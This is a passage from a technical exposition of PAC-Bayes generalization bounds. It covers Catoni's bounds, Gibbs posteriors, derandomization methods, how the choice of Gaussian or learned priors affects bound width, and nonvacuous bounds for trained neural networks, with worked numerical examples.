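Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, replaced Hoeffding's lemma with an exact calculation for zero-one losses:

L(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ/n) L̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) )

A simpler, slightly weaker version is linear in the training error and the divergence:

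L(Q) ≤ λ / ( n(1 − exp(−λ/n)) ) × [ L̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ ]

With a training error of 3%, a divergence of 100 nats and n = 10,000, Catoni's exact version limits the risk to 6.1% if the analyst happened to choose λ = 7,450, but to 13.9% with λ = 1,000. The kl form gives 6.2% without any λ. It is equivalent to Catoni's exact version with the best λ chosen after seeing the data and ln(2√n) added to the divergence. When the average training error is zero, Catoni's limit becomes 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n), with no λ to choose.

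For a fixed λ, minimizing either of Catoni's forms over Q means minimizing L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The solution is the Gibbs posterior:

Q_λ(h) = P(h) exp(−λ L̂(h)) / E_P[ exp(−λ L̂) ]

Q_λ is the minimizer because, for any Q, the quantity to minimize equals KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ plus a term that does not depend on Q, and the divergence is smallest when Q equals Q_λ. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where distributions of this form describe particles at a given temperature. The parameter λ corresponds to the inverse temperature.

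At λ = 0, the Gibbs posterior equals the prior. As λ grows, the weight moves towards the hypotheses with the lowest training error. With λ = 7,450 and 10,000 examples, each additional training error multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.47. Hypotheses with the same training error keep their relative weights from the prior.

PAC-Bayes bounds can improve on the union bound when Q spreads its weight over many good hypotheses. Take the class of 2^20 hypotheses with a uniform prior, and suppose that 1,000 of them share the lowest training error. If Q weights these equally, KL(Q‖P) is 7.0, compared with 13.9 if Q is concentrated on one hypothesis. At n = 10,000, the square-root form then has a width of 0.028, compared with 0.033 for the concentrated Q and 0.029 for the union bound. The union bound is tighter if Q spreads over fewer than 2√n equally good hypotheses, which is 200 here, because the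 reduction in KL is then too small to offset the ln(2√n) term in the PAC-Bayes bound.

Alquier warns that a bad λ makes a Gibbs posterior a worse predictor, whereas for a learner that simply minimizes training error, it only makes the reported bound worse. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it will probably perform poorly in practice.

Seldin describes a relaxation of the kl form that avoids fixing λ in advance. In that version λ ranges from 0 to 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all Q and all λ in the range satisfy

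L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) / (1 − λ/2) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/2) n )

An algorithm can alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior with exponent λn and updating λ with a closed-form formula. Each step lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may not reach the global minimum. For most infinite classes, practitioners cannot compute the normalizing constant of the Gibbs posterior exactly, so they often restrict Q to a simple family such as Gaussians.

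### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee covers L(Q), the average risk under Q. L(Q) is the long-run error rate of a Gibbs predictor, which draws a new hypothesis from Q for every prediction. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) stresses that the guarantee does not extend to any particular hypothesis drawn from Q.

Suppose Q puts 99% of its weight on rules with a risk of 2% and 1% on a rule that is always wrong. The average risk, L(Q), is just under 3%. Someone who draws a new rule for each prediction will see that error rate, but someone who draws one rule and keeps it has a 1% chance of being wrong every time. The average still limits how much weight Q can put on bad rules. If L(Q) is at most 3%, Markov's inequality implies that at most 6% of the weight is on rules with a risk of 50% or more.

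The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so we can search for the Q with the smallest bound without any further correction. Seldin compares uniform bounds to a buffet and PAC-Bayes bounds to a restaurant where customers pay on the way out for the dishes they took.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows the width until training has finished. An analyst can calculate in advance how many examples will bring a uniform bound's width down to 0.05, but the same calculation for a PAC-Bayes bound requires a guess at KL(Q‖P). If the divergence is 2n nats or more, the square-root form is vacuous whatever the training error.

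### Concentrating on one hypothesis

When Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem becomes

kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n

This is the Occam bound in its kl form with ln(2√n) added. The added term is 5.3 for 10,000 examples and 7.6 for a million. It widens the square-root form by about 15% for a class of 2^20 hypotheses, and by less for larger classes. A PAC-Bayes theorem therefore gives a limit for each hypothesis in a countable class, but the limit depends on P(h) and is slightly looser than the union bound's.

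With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite if Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis. Suppose the university puts a uniform prior on pass marks between 0 and 100, and Q is uniform on an interval of width w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(100/w), which is 4.6 nats for an interval one mark wide and 9.2 for an interval a hundredth of a mark wide. At n = 10,000, these give bound widths of 0.025 and 0.030. Every tenfold narrowing of the interval adds 2.3 nats, so the divergence grows without limit as the interval shrinks to a point.

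Catoni proposes a way to randomize without changing any prediction on the training data. The learner picks a hypothesis as usual, then spreads Q, in proportion to P, over all hypotheses that label the training inputs the same way as the chosen one. The training error stays the same, and the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the total prior weight of these hypotheses. For pass marks, they are the marks between two neighbouring grades.

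This construction links the divergence to the VC dimension d. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (en/d)^d groups, so a group with at least the average prior weight has a divergence of at most d ln(en/d). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this limit is 79 nats, which gives the square-root form a width of 0.066. The standard VC bound has a width of 0.27, but it covers every hypothesis in the class and does not require randomization. If the learner ends up in a group with very little prior weight, the PAC-Bayes width can be much larger.

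### The extra logarithm

Langford asked whether a PAC-Bayes bound could exactly match the Occam bound when Q is a single hypothesis. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) give a partial answer in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*. They use the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same operation to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

Their argument compares a hypothesis drawn from P, independently of the sample, with the hypothesis for which the sample is most misleading. For the independent hypothesis, the test-set bound fails with probability at most δ. The data-processing inequality then limits how much more often it can fail for the most misleading one. The limit involves the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an adjustable order α that includes the KL divergence as the limit α → 1. For a finite class and any α above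 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ ( ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α−1)) ln(1/δ) ) / n

where P_min is the smallest prior weight of any hypothesis. As α grows without limit, the factor α/(α−1) falls to 1. If the prior is also uniform, the formula is exactly the Occam bound, without ln(2√n).

Guan and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated classification problem with 50 hypotheses, a uniform prior, δ = 0.025 and between 100 and 1,600 examples. At 1,600 examples, the standard PAC-Bayes formula limits the kl divergence for a single hypothesis to 0.0075. The new formula with very large α and the ordinary union bound both limit it to 0.0048.

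The improvement is therefore narrow. In the limiting case, the argument multiplies the failure probability by 1/P_min, which for a uniform prior is the same factor |H| that the union bound uses. With other priors, the new formula does worse than the Occam bound. In the earlier example where 32 favoured rules shared half of δ, the Occam bound gave those rules a width of 0.019, while the new formula gives every rule the width of the least favoured one, 0.030. The new formula also lacks the standard theorem's main advantage, a term that shrinks when Q spreads over many good hypotheses.

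### From a randomized predictor to a deterministic one

Most applications need a predictor that always gives the same answer for the same input. Several methods give a guarantee for such a predictor, but each has a drawback.

A majority vote predicts the label that has the most weight under Q. In binary classification, the vote can be wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of the weight are wrong, so by Markov's inequality its risk is at most twice the average risk, 2L(Q). A PAC-Bayes limit of 6.2% gives a limit of 12.4% for the vote, and a PAC-Bayes limit above 50% gives a vacuous one. The factor of 2 cannot be lowered in general. If hypotheses with slightly more than half of the weight err on the same examples, and no hypothesis errs anywhere else, the vote errs almost twice as often as the average hypothesis.

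Votes usually do better than this, because different hypotheses make different mistakes. Seldin presents a pairwise bound that accounts for this. The risk of the vote is at most four times the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from Q are both wrong on the same example. If ten equally weighted hypotheses each err on a different tenth of the examples, the vote is never wrong. The factor-2 bound gives 20% and the pairwise bound gives 4%. But if all the hypotheses are identical, the pairwise bound is twice the factor-2 bound. Estimating the joint error rate from data also doubles the KL term, since the bound has to cover pairs of hypotheses.

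For losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared error, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss. This does not hold in general for the zero-one loss, which is not convex.

A disintegrated bound applies to a single hypothesis h drawn once from Q and then kept. Catoni's version uses the log ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) at the drawn hypothesis instead of its average, KL(Q‖P). The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws of both the sample and h. The analyst must also fix the procedure that turns the sample into Q before seeing the sample, whereas the standard theorem allows any Q chosen afterwards.

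Catoni shows that, for a Gibbs posterior, the bound for a single draw is the same as the bound for the average, because L̂(h) + ln(Q_λ(h)/P(h))/λ has the same value for every h. If one hypothesis has a higher training error than another, its log ratio is lower by exactly enough to keep the sum the same.

For other posteriors, the log ratio can vary widely from draw to draw, which makes it hard to minimize during training. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a Rényi divergence between Q and P, which does not depend on the draw, and used the resulting bound to train neural networks. They calculate that, with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, moving from the average to a single draw adds only about 0.002 to the limit on the kl divergence. But both bounds in that comparison use the Rényi divergence, which for orders above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence. For two Gaussians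 with the same spread, the order-2 version is twice as large.

A disintegrated bound still needs randomness, because if Q is a point mass and P is continuous, the log ratio is infinite, as is KL(Q‖P). That randomness can come from training. Alquier describes work by Clerico and colleagues on gradient descent in which P is the distribution of the random starting weights and Q is the distribution of the final weights. The bound then applies to the trained predictor, whose only randomness apart from the data comes from the starting weights.

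Margin arguments avoid the random draw. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) explains the approach with a method by Neyshabur and colleagues. Suppose Q adds so little noise to a network's weights that every score changes by less than γ/4, and the margin therefore changes by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies an example, every noisy version has a margin below γ/2 on it. If a noisy version has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin of at most γ. A PAC-Bayes bound that counts margins of at most γ/2 as errors for the noisy networks therefore also limits the error rate of the original.

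The drawback is that every training example with a margin of γ or less counts as an error. A larger γ allows more noise and so a smaller divergence, but it also increases the number of these errors. Gradient-based training cannot minimize that number directly, so the learner has to train on a different loss from the one in the bound. In a variant by Banerjee and colleagues, the noise only has to be small with high probability, but this adds an error term that does not shrink as n grows.

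Lemire Paquin and colleagues take a different approach that works for smooth losses and covers the predictor whose weights are the mean of Q. Let w̄ be that mean. The difference L(w̄) − L(Q), known as the Jensen gap, measures how much the risk changes when the mean replaces the randomized predictor. The training data have a corresponding gap, L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q). Adding and subtracting these terms shows that the cost of using w̄ is exactly

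[ L(w̄) − L(Q) ] − [ L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q) ]

The added term is itself a generalization gap, for the Jensen gap instead of the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to bound it for all means within a given distance of the origin. The resulting terms depend on how sharply the network's scores change with the weights, and they all go to zero as n grows. With a fixed prior, reducing the spread of Q makes these terms smaller but increases KL(Q‖P).

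Their method therefore uses a uniform bound for the part of the risk that the PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover. The method also requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to the zero-one loss. Cross-entropy, a common training loss, is at least ln 2 on every misclassified example, so multiplying a bound on its expected value by 1.44 gives a bound on the error rate.

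## How the choice of prior changes the bound

A poor prior can loosen a PAC-Bayes bound but doesn't invalidate it, provided the analyst chooses the prior without looking at the sample. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the prior need not give any weight to the true hypothesis, and that the training algorithm need not use the same prior as the bound. Suppose the university's prior puts 99.9% of its weight on absurd rules, such as passing every student with an even ID number, and shares the remaining 0.1% among sensible pass marks. The limit on the risk of a sensible pass mark will be higher than under a better prior, but it will still hold in at least 95% of samples.

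A bad prior can widen the bound without limit, but even a prior that matches the posterior exactly leaves the square-root form with a width of 0.020 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a prior far from every good policy (a rule for choosing actions) can make the bound vacuous even with abundant data. With a divergence of a million nats, for example, the square-root form is vacuous for any sample of 500,000 examples or fewer. If the prior gives zero weight to hypotheses that Q uses, the bound is vacuous at every sample size.

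### Discrete priors

When Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), so dividing P(h) by a thousand adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, whatever P(h) was before. In the earlier example, with a uniform prior over 2^20 hypotheses, the width was 0.033. Giving h a thousand times less weight raises the width to 0.038, and giving it a million times less raises it to 0.042. In the thousandfold case, about a third more examples would bring the width back to 0.033. A prior that gives h half of all the weight lowers the width to 0.021, which is close to the minimum.

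Catoni derives the exact cost of using one prior instead of another. A learning procedure produces a different posterior Q for each sample. Let Q̄ be the average of these posteriors over all possible samples. For any prior P,

average of KL(Q‖P) = average of KL(Q‖Q̄) + KL(Q̄‖P)

The first term on the right measures how much the procedure's output depends on the sample. It does not involve P, so no choice of prior can change it. The second term is zero when P equals the average posterior Q̄, so Q̄ is the best possible prior.

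Suppose a procedure selects rule A in 90% of samples and rule B in the other 10%. The best prior gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence averages 0.33 nats. It averages 0.69 nats with equal weights and 2.08 nats with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

The analyst cannot compute the ideal prior, Q̄, because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Catoni therefore expects the prior used in practice to be usually more spread out than Q̄. He also analyses priors that favour hypotheses with low true risk. These priors are valid because the true risk does not depend on the sample. The analyst cannot compute them either, so Catoni uses the sample to derive an upper bound on the posterior's divergence from them.

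### Gaussian priors

For models with continuous weights, such as neural networks, analysts often choose Gaussians for both P and Q. Consider a single weight w. Let Q have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let P have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

ln(σ/s) − (w − μ)²/(2s²) + (w − μ₀)²/(2σ²)

The divergence is the average of this expression when w comes from Q. Under Q, the average of (w − μ)² is s², and the average of (w − μ₀)² is s² + (μ − μ₀)². Substituting these gives

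KL(Q‖P) = ln(σ/s) + s²/(2σ²) − 1/2 + (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ²)

If the weights are independent, their divergences add. When P and Q have the same standard deviation σ, only the last term remains, and the total is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². Doubling the distance quadruples the divergence, which doubles the width of the bound once the divergence dominates the other terms in the bound.

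The university's pass mark has only one parameter. Suppose the learner draws it from a Gaussian centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior has the same standard deviation but is centred on 50. The divergence is 50 nats, which gives a width of 0.054 at n = 10,000. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 10 reduces the divergence to 2.3 nats and the width to 0.023. If the prior had been correctly centred on 60, the divergence would have been 1.8 nats with the wider prior and zero with the narrower one. With one parameter, a wider prior therefore protects against a wrong guess while adding little to the divergence when the guess is right.

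With a million parameters, the same insurance would cost 1.8 million nats. Even a slight mismatch becomes expensive. If the prior's standard deviation is 10% larger than the posterior's, each weight contributes

ln(1.1) + 1/(2 × 1.21) − 1/2 = 0.0085 nats

and a million weights contribute about 8,500 nats. The table shows what this and other mismatches do to a network with a million weights, 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1.

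| Prior compared with the posterior | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0.009 |
| Same centre, standard deviation 1% larger | 98 | 0.03 |
| Same centre, standard deviation 10% larger | 8,500 | 0.27 |
| Same centre, standard deviation 10% smaller | 11,900 | 0.32 |
| Same centre, standard deviation twice as large | 318,000 | 1.6 |
| Same standard deviation, each centre off by 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.20 |

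A small mismatch in the prior's standard deviation increases the KL divergence by roughly the square of the relative error for each weight. An error of 1% therefore adds about a hundredth as much as an error of 10%. Analysts can avoid most of this increase by preparing a list of standard deviations in advance and splitting δ among them. A thousand values spaced 1% apart cover a range of more than 20,000 to 1 and add only 6.9 nats in total.

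### How much weight good predictors need

The Gaussian formulas penalize every difference between P and Q, including differences in weights that do not affect the predictions. A learner that can choose any posterior does not need to change those weights from the prior.

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem for bounds that depend on Q only through its average training error and its divergence from P. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are of this kind, including the kl form. Two exceptions are bounds that also use the variance of the losses and a recent kind based on betting strategies. For the bounds the theorem covers, the best value that any posterior can attain depends only on how much of the prior's weight is on hypotheses with each level of training error.

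The best PAC-Bayes bound depends on the prior P only through how much weight P gives to each level of training error. If we group the hypotheses by training error and redistribute a posterior Q's weight within each group in proportion to P, the average training error stays the same and the divergence of Q from P cannot increase. Finding the best posterior therefore only requires choosing how much weight to give each level of error. For example, if 1% of the prior is on hypotheses with a training error of 2% and the rest is on hypotheses with an error of 50%, a learner with 10,000 examples can get an upper bound on risk of about 2.8% from the kl form, whether the class is a set of 100 rules or a network with a billion weights.

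The theorem implies that if a prior distributes training error in the same way on a real dataset and on a copy with shuffled labels, the best bound is the same for both. No predictor can beat chance on shuffled labels, so a valid bound must be poor there, and so equally poor on the real data. A prior can therefore give a good bound on the real data only if it puts more weight on predictors that fit the real labels than on predictors that fit the shuffled ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that Gaussian priors on the weights of very wide and very deep networks do not meet this condition, because the outputs of such networks barely depend on the input.

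A prior can give a good bound even if its average predictor is bad. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show this with 500 examples and two predictors, one with no training errors and the other wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average training error is 25%. They use the version of Catoni's bound that rests on Hoeffding's lemma, with λ = 100 and δ = 0.05. The Gibbs posterior puts practically all its weight on the perfect predictor. The training error is then zero, and the other terms of the bound are

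λ/(8n) + ln(2)/λ + ln(1/δ)/λ = 0.025 + 0.007 + 0.030 = 0.062

If the prior instead puts all its weight on a single predictor with a training error of 10%, the posterior has to equal the prior, so the divergence is zero and the bound is 0.100 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.155. The first prior has a much higher average error, but it gives the better bound because a posterior concentrated on the perfect predictor has a divergence of only ln 2 from it.

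Even a very small weight on good predictors can be enough. Suppose a fraction p of the prior is on perfect predictors and the rest is useless. If Q keeps only the perfect ones, the divergence is ln(1/p), and the same bound with the best λ is √((ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). To bring this down to a target G, the prior needs

p ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a similar requirement without assuming perfect predictors. They apply it to 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits. For a risk limit of 1.5% at δ = 0.035, the prior must put a weight of at least about 5 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below about 1.7%.

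They argue that this condition is hard to meet with a prior that ignores the data. A prior that guesses every label independently has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of being accurate enough. If the prior already sorts the images perfectly into ten groups and only guesses which digit belongs to which group, the chance is 1 in 10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is high enough. But if it sorts them into 20 pure groups and labels each group at random, the chance is about 10⁻²⁰, which is too low.

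The exact threshold depends heavily on the bound, however. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would require less prior weight on good predictors. The prior with 20 groups gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to labelling every group correctly, so the divergence is 46 nats. For this prior, the Hoeffding version of Catoni's bound limits the risk to 2.0%, which misses the target of 1.5%, but the kl form limits it to 0.09%. Good predictors still need some prior weight under the kl form, but far less than the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹² suggests.

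How much prior probability lies near good predictors also depends on how a model's weights combine. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and we want an excess risk of at most 0.0001. If the excess risk is a² + b², the good settings form a small disc that contains 0.008% of the prior, so concentrating Q on it gives a KL divergence of 9.5 nats. If the weights matter only through their product and the excess risk is (ab)², every setting with either weight near zero is good. These settings contain 5.6% of the prior, and the KL divergence is only 2.9 nats.

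*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to larger models. Its bound for a Gibbs posterior depends on an integral over the prior, in which predictors with low risk count most. In a regular model, where each of the d parameters has its own effect on the risk, the leading term of the complexity is (d/2) ln n for n examples. For ten parameters and 10,000 examples, that is 46 nats. In models where many parameter settings give the same predictor, a smaller number replaces d/2, because directions in parameter space that leave the risk unchanged do not add to the complexity. Wang and Yang calculate this number, or an upper limit on it, for neural networks and for filling in missing entries of a matrix. In both cases, their bounds are much tighter than ones based on the size of the whole parameter space.

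### Which hypotheses to prefer

The prior has to favour good predictors, but the theory doesn't identify which predictors are good. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same is true of uniform bounds.

One example uses functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose the training data show that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these data, but at x = 0 f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. There are 361 linear functions and 361 cubic functions with the same two leading terms as f₂. Because both classes have 361 functions, the union bound has the same width whichever class the analyst commits to in advance. Most people would choose the linear functions, although the bound doesn't favor them.

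Adding a fixed function g to every function in a class leaves the class's Rademacher complexity unchanged, however complicated g is. Each function's score against the random signs changes by the same amount, (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ), so the same function still has the best score. The added amount averages to zero over the random signs, so the average best score, which is the Rademacher complexity, stays the same.

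The Rademacher complexity of a class of linear predictors depends on how far the class extends around its own centre, so shifting the whole class to a distant part of the weight space doesn't change it. The usual bound on this complexity is proportional to the largest norm (length) of any weight vector in the class, which gives the common but mistaken impression that predictors with small weights generalize better. Similarly, reversing the predictions of every classifier in a class on the same arbitrary set of inputs doesn't change the VC dimension, because the class can still label exactly as many points in every possible way.

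Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds stays the same if the same invertible transformation is applied to both the prior P and the posterior Q. If P gives rule A a weight of 0.01 and Q puts all its weight on A, the divergence is ln 100. If we swap A with a bizarre rule B in both distributions, the divergence is still ln 100. A prior that favours strange rules therefore works just as well as one that favours simple rules, provided the learner ends up choosing a strange rule.

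These arguments apply to the width, but the bound on the risk also includes the training error. Rule B will usually fit the data badly, and the analyst can tell from the high training error that the preference was poor. The analyst can therefore check afterwards whether the prior or the class suited the problem, but cannot use the theory to choose one beforehand. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that experience with earlier problems does not remove this difficulty, because applying that experience to a new problem is itself learning and requires a preference.

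With a uniform bound, the designer can express a preference only by leaving hypotheses out of H. A prior can also favor some hypotheses in H over others. Wilson argues for keeping a flexible class and preferring its simple members. In one of his experiments, on three regression problems of different complexity, a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term does as well as or better than both an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15 and one of degree 2, at every sample size. The experiment measures prediction error, not the tightness of any bound, but it shows that a mild preference for simplicity can work on both simple and complicated problems.

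### When the prior also guides learning

If an analyst uses the prior only to certify a predictor, a poor choice affects only the certificate. But many learning rules also use the prior to choose Q, typically by minimizing the training error plus a multiple of KL(Q‖P). A poor prior then makes the predictor itself worse, just as a bad λ does for the Gibbs posterior. The prior may even be implicit. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) model the stochastic training of a neural network as a rule of this kind, where the prior is the distribution of the starting weights and the multiple of the KL term shrinks during training.

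Bayes' rule implies a particular multiple, and it can be too small. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analyse a rule that chooses Q to minimize

n H(L̂(Q)) + c KL(Q‖P)

subject to L̂(Q) being at most 1/2. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, and the divergence is also in bits. The first term is approximately the number of bits it takes to list which training labels a hypothesis gets wrong. The constant c, which Zhu and colleagues call λ, controls how much the prior counts. It works in the opposite direction to the λ of the Gibbs posterior, where a larger value gives the data more influence.

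With c = 1, the rule is equivalent to a standard Bayesian method, which assumes that a true hypothesis generates the labels and that noise then flips each label with the same probability. The method estimates this probability from the data and applies Bayes' rule to the hypotheses. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can continue to overfit however large the sample is. Even if the prior gives substantial weight to a hypothesis with a 10% error rate, the chosen predictor's error rate can approach 28% as n grows.

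The failure comes from the number of bits needed to list a rule's training errors. With n = 10,000, a good rule with a training error of 10% needs 10,000 × H(0.1) = 4,690 bits for this list, plus about 3 bits if its prior weight is 0.1. Suppose the class also contains infinitely many bad rules, each with a true error rate of 27%, whose errors are independent of one another. The chance that a given bad rule makes no training errors is 0.73^10,000, or about 2^−4,540, so about one of the first 2^4,540 bad rules is expected to make none. If the prior weights fall slowly enough, that rule needs about 4,560 bits for its prior weight and none for a list of errors. Its total is lower than the good rule's, so the learner chooses it.

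The same argument works for any true error rate below 1 − 2^−H(0.1), which is 27.8%. Collecting more data does not help, because both totals grow in proportion to n.

The PAC-Bayes bound holds in this example. At δ = 0.05, its kl form limits the bad rule's risk to 27.2%, which is almost tight, and the good rule's risk to 11.4%. A learner that minimized the bound itself would therefore choose the good rule. In general, the posterior with the lowest bound has a risk no higher than that bound, which is at most the good rule's bound. The good rule's bound approaches 10% as n grows.

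A larger c reduces the overfitting. The table shows the worst-case error rate in the limit of large n when an error rate of 10% is achievable, calculated with the formula of Zhu and colleagues.

| Weight c on the KL term | Worst-case limit of the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 11% |
| Growing with n, but more slowly than n/log n | 10% |

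The excess error goes to zero only if c grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice is about √(n/(KL(Q\*‖P) + log₂ n)), where Q\* is the good predictor that the learner is trying to match. The excess error then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with n = 10,000, this gives c ≈ 25. At an average training error of 10%, each additional error divides a hypothesis's weight by 9 when c = 1, but lowers it by only about 8% when c = 25.

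If c grows faster than n, the learner underfits because the posterior stays close to the prior regardless of the data. If the prior puts a weight of 0.1 on the good rule and 0.9 on rules that are right half the time, the error rate approaches 46%.

In Bayesian terms, choosing c above 1 amounts to adding a prior on the noise level that favours noise near 50%, and does so more strongly as n increases. This counteracts the tendency to treat zero training error as proof that the labels contain no noise. Zhu and colleagues show that a prior on the noise level that does not change with n leaves the worst-case limit at 28%. A full Bayesian analysis, which averages over noise levels instead of estimating a single one, can overfit just as badly. It is an open question whether a growing c also prevents this overfitting in the full Bayesian analysis.

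All of these limits are worst cases over the prior and the data distribution, including distributions that violate the Bayesian model of the noise. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the same limits for discrete priors and a learner that selects a single hypothesis. They point out that a particular prior can do better than the worst case. For example, with c = 0 the worst-case limit is an error rate of 100%, but a learner that picks the shortest computer program that fits the data avoids it.

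## Priors learned from data, and the comparison with a test set

The easiest way to find a prior that favours good predictors is to learn it from data. But a PAC-Bayes bound needs a prior that does not depend on the examples used in the bound, so learning the prior either reduces n or adds a term to the bound.

### Ideal priors that nobody can compute

The prior with the smallest average divergence is the average posterior Q̄. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls it the oracle prior because computing it requires the true data distribution.

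Catoni's priors that favour hypotheses with low true risk, known as localized priors, have the same problem. Each one reweights an ordinary prior P:

P_λ(h) = P(h) exp(−λ L(h)) / E_P[ exp(−λ L) ]

This is the formula for the Gibbs posterior Q_λ with the true risk in place of the training error. Writing out the divergence in each direction and adding the two gives

KL(Q_λ‖P_λ) + KL(P_λ‖Q_λ) = λ [ (L(Q_λ) − L̂(Q_λ)) − (L(P_λ) − L̂(P_λ)) ]

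The divergence therefore comes only from the gaps between risk and training error. If no gap exceeds 0.01 in either direction and λ = 1,000, the divergence is at most 20 nats, even for a network with millions of weights. Catoni's upper bound on this divergence, computed from the sample, adds further terms.

Dziugaite and colleagues found that an analyst can sometimes get a tighter bound than the oracle prior gives by setting some examples aside, letting the prior depend on them, and computing the bound on the rest. They prove this for a bound that is linear in the training error and the divergence. The important quantity in that bound is the divergence per example used to compute it. If the prior depends on a randomly chosen half of the sample, the average divergence has to fall by slightly more than half for the bound to improve.

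Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, with a few informative inputs and many that are pure noise. The learner passes through the data once with step size 1/t at example t, so early examples leave much more noise in the weights than later ones. The first 24 examples account for about 98% of that noise's variance. No prior fixed in advance can account for this noise, and the bound is vacuous with the oracle prior. With the best prior that depends on the first 24 examples, the expected bound on the remaining 76 is about 0.15.

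### A list of prior widths

The most limited use of the data is to choose a single number in the prior. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a Gaussian prior whose centre they fixed in advance and whose variance they chose from an infinite list, c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The j-th entry gets a share 6δ/(π²j²) of the failure probability, and the shares add up to δ. Choosing entry j adds ln(π²j²/6) to the divergence, which is 14.3 nats for the thousandth entry. The bound still uses all n examples, so the choice barely weakens it. But the prior's centre stays fixed, and most of the divergence usually comes from the distance between the centres of the prior and the posterior.

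Dziugaite and Roy started from a network already trained by stochastic gradient descent. They then used gradient descent to adjust a Gaussian posterior around its weights, with a separate variance for each weight, to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They expected this to work if the trained network lay in a large region of weight space where most networks are nearly as accurate. In that case, a wide posterior has a low training error and a moderate divergence from the prior.

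On a two-class version of MNIST, the method gave upper bounds on the error rate of between 16% and 22%, depending on the network. As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than examples. They report that a VC bound on MNIST is already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer, and that the Rademacher bounds they tried were vacuous too. However, held-out data gave an upper bound of about 3%.

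Later work improved the training procedure for priors of this kind. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on all ten MNIST digits, using Gaussian priors centred on random weights. An older training objective gave an upper bound of 42.5% on the error rate. Three different objectives, each with a tuned weight on the divergence, gave 31.5%, so the choice of objective no longer seems to be the main obstacle to a tighter bound.

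On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best upper bound on the error rate was 73.8%, for a network with about 10,000 weights. Random guessing has an error rate of 90%. The bound for a network with about 316,000 weights was almost as low, at 75.8%. For still larger networks, the posterior stayed at the prior and the bound was vacuous.

### Splitting the data

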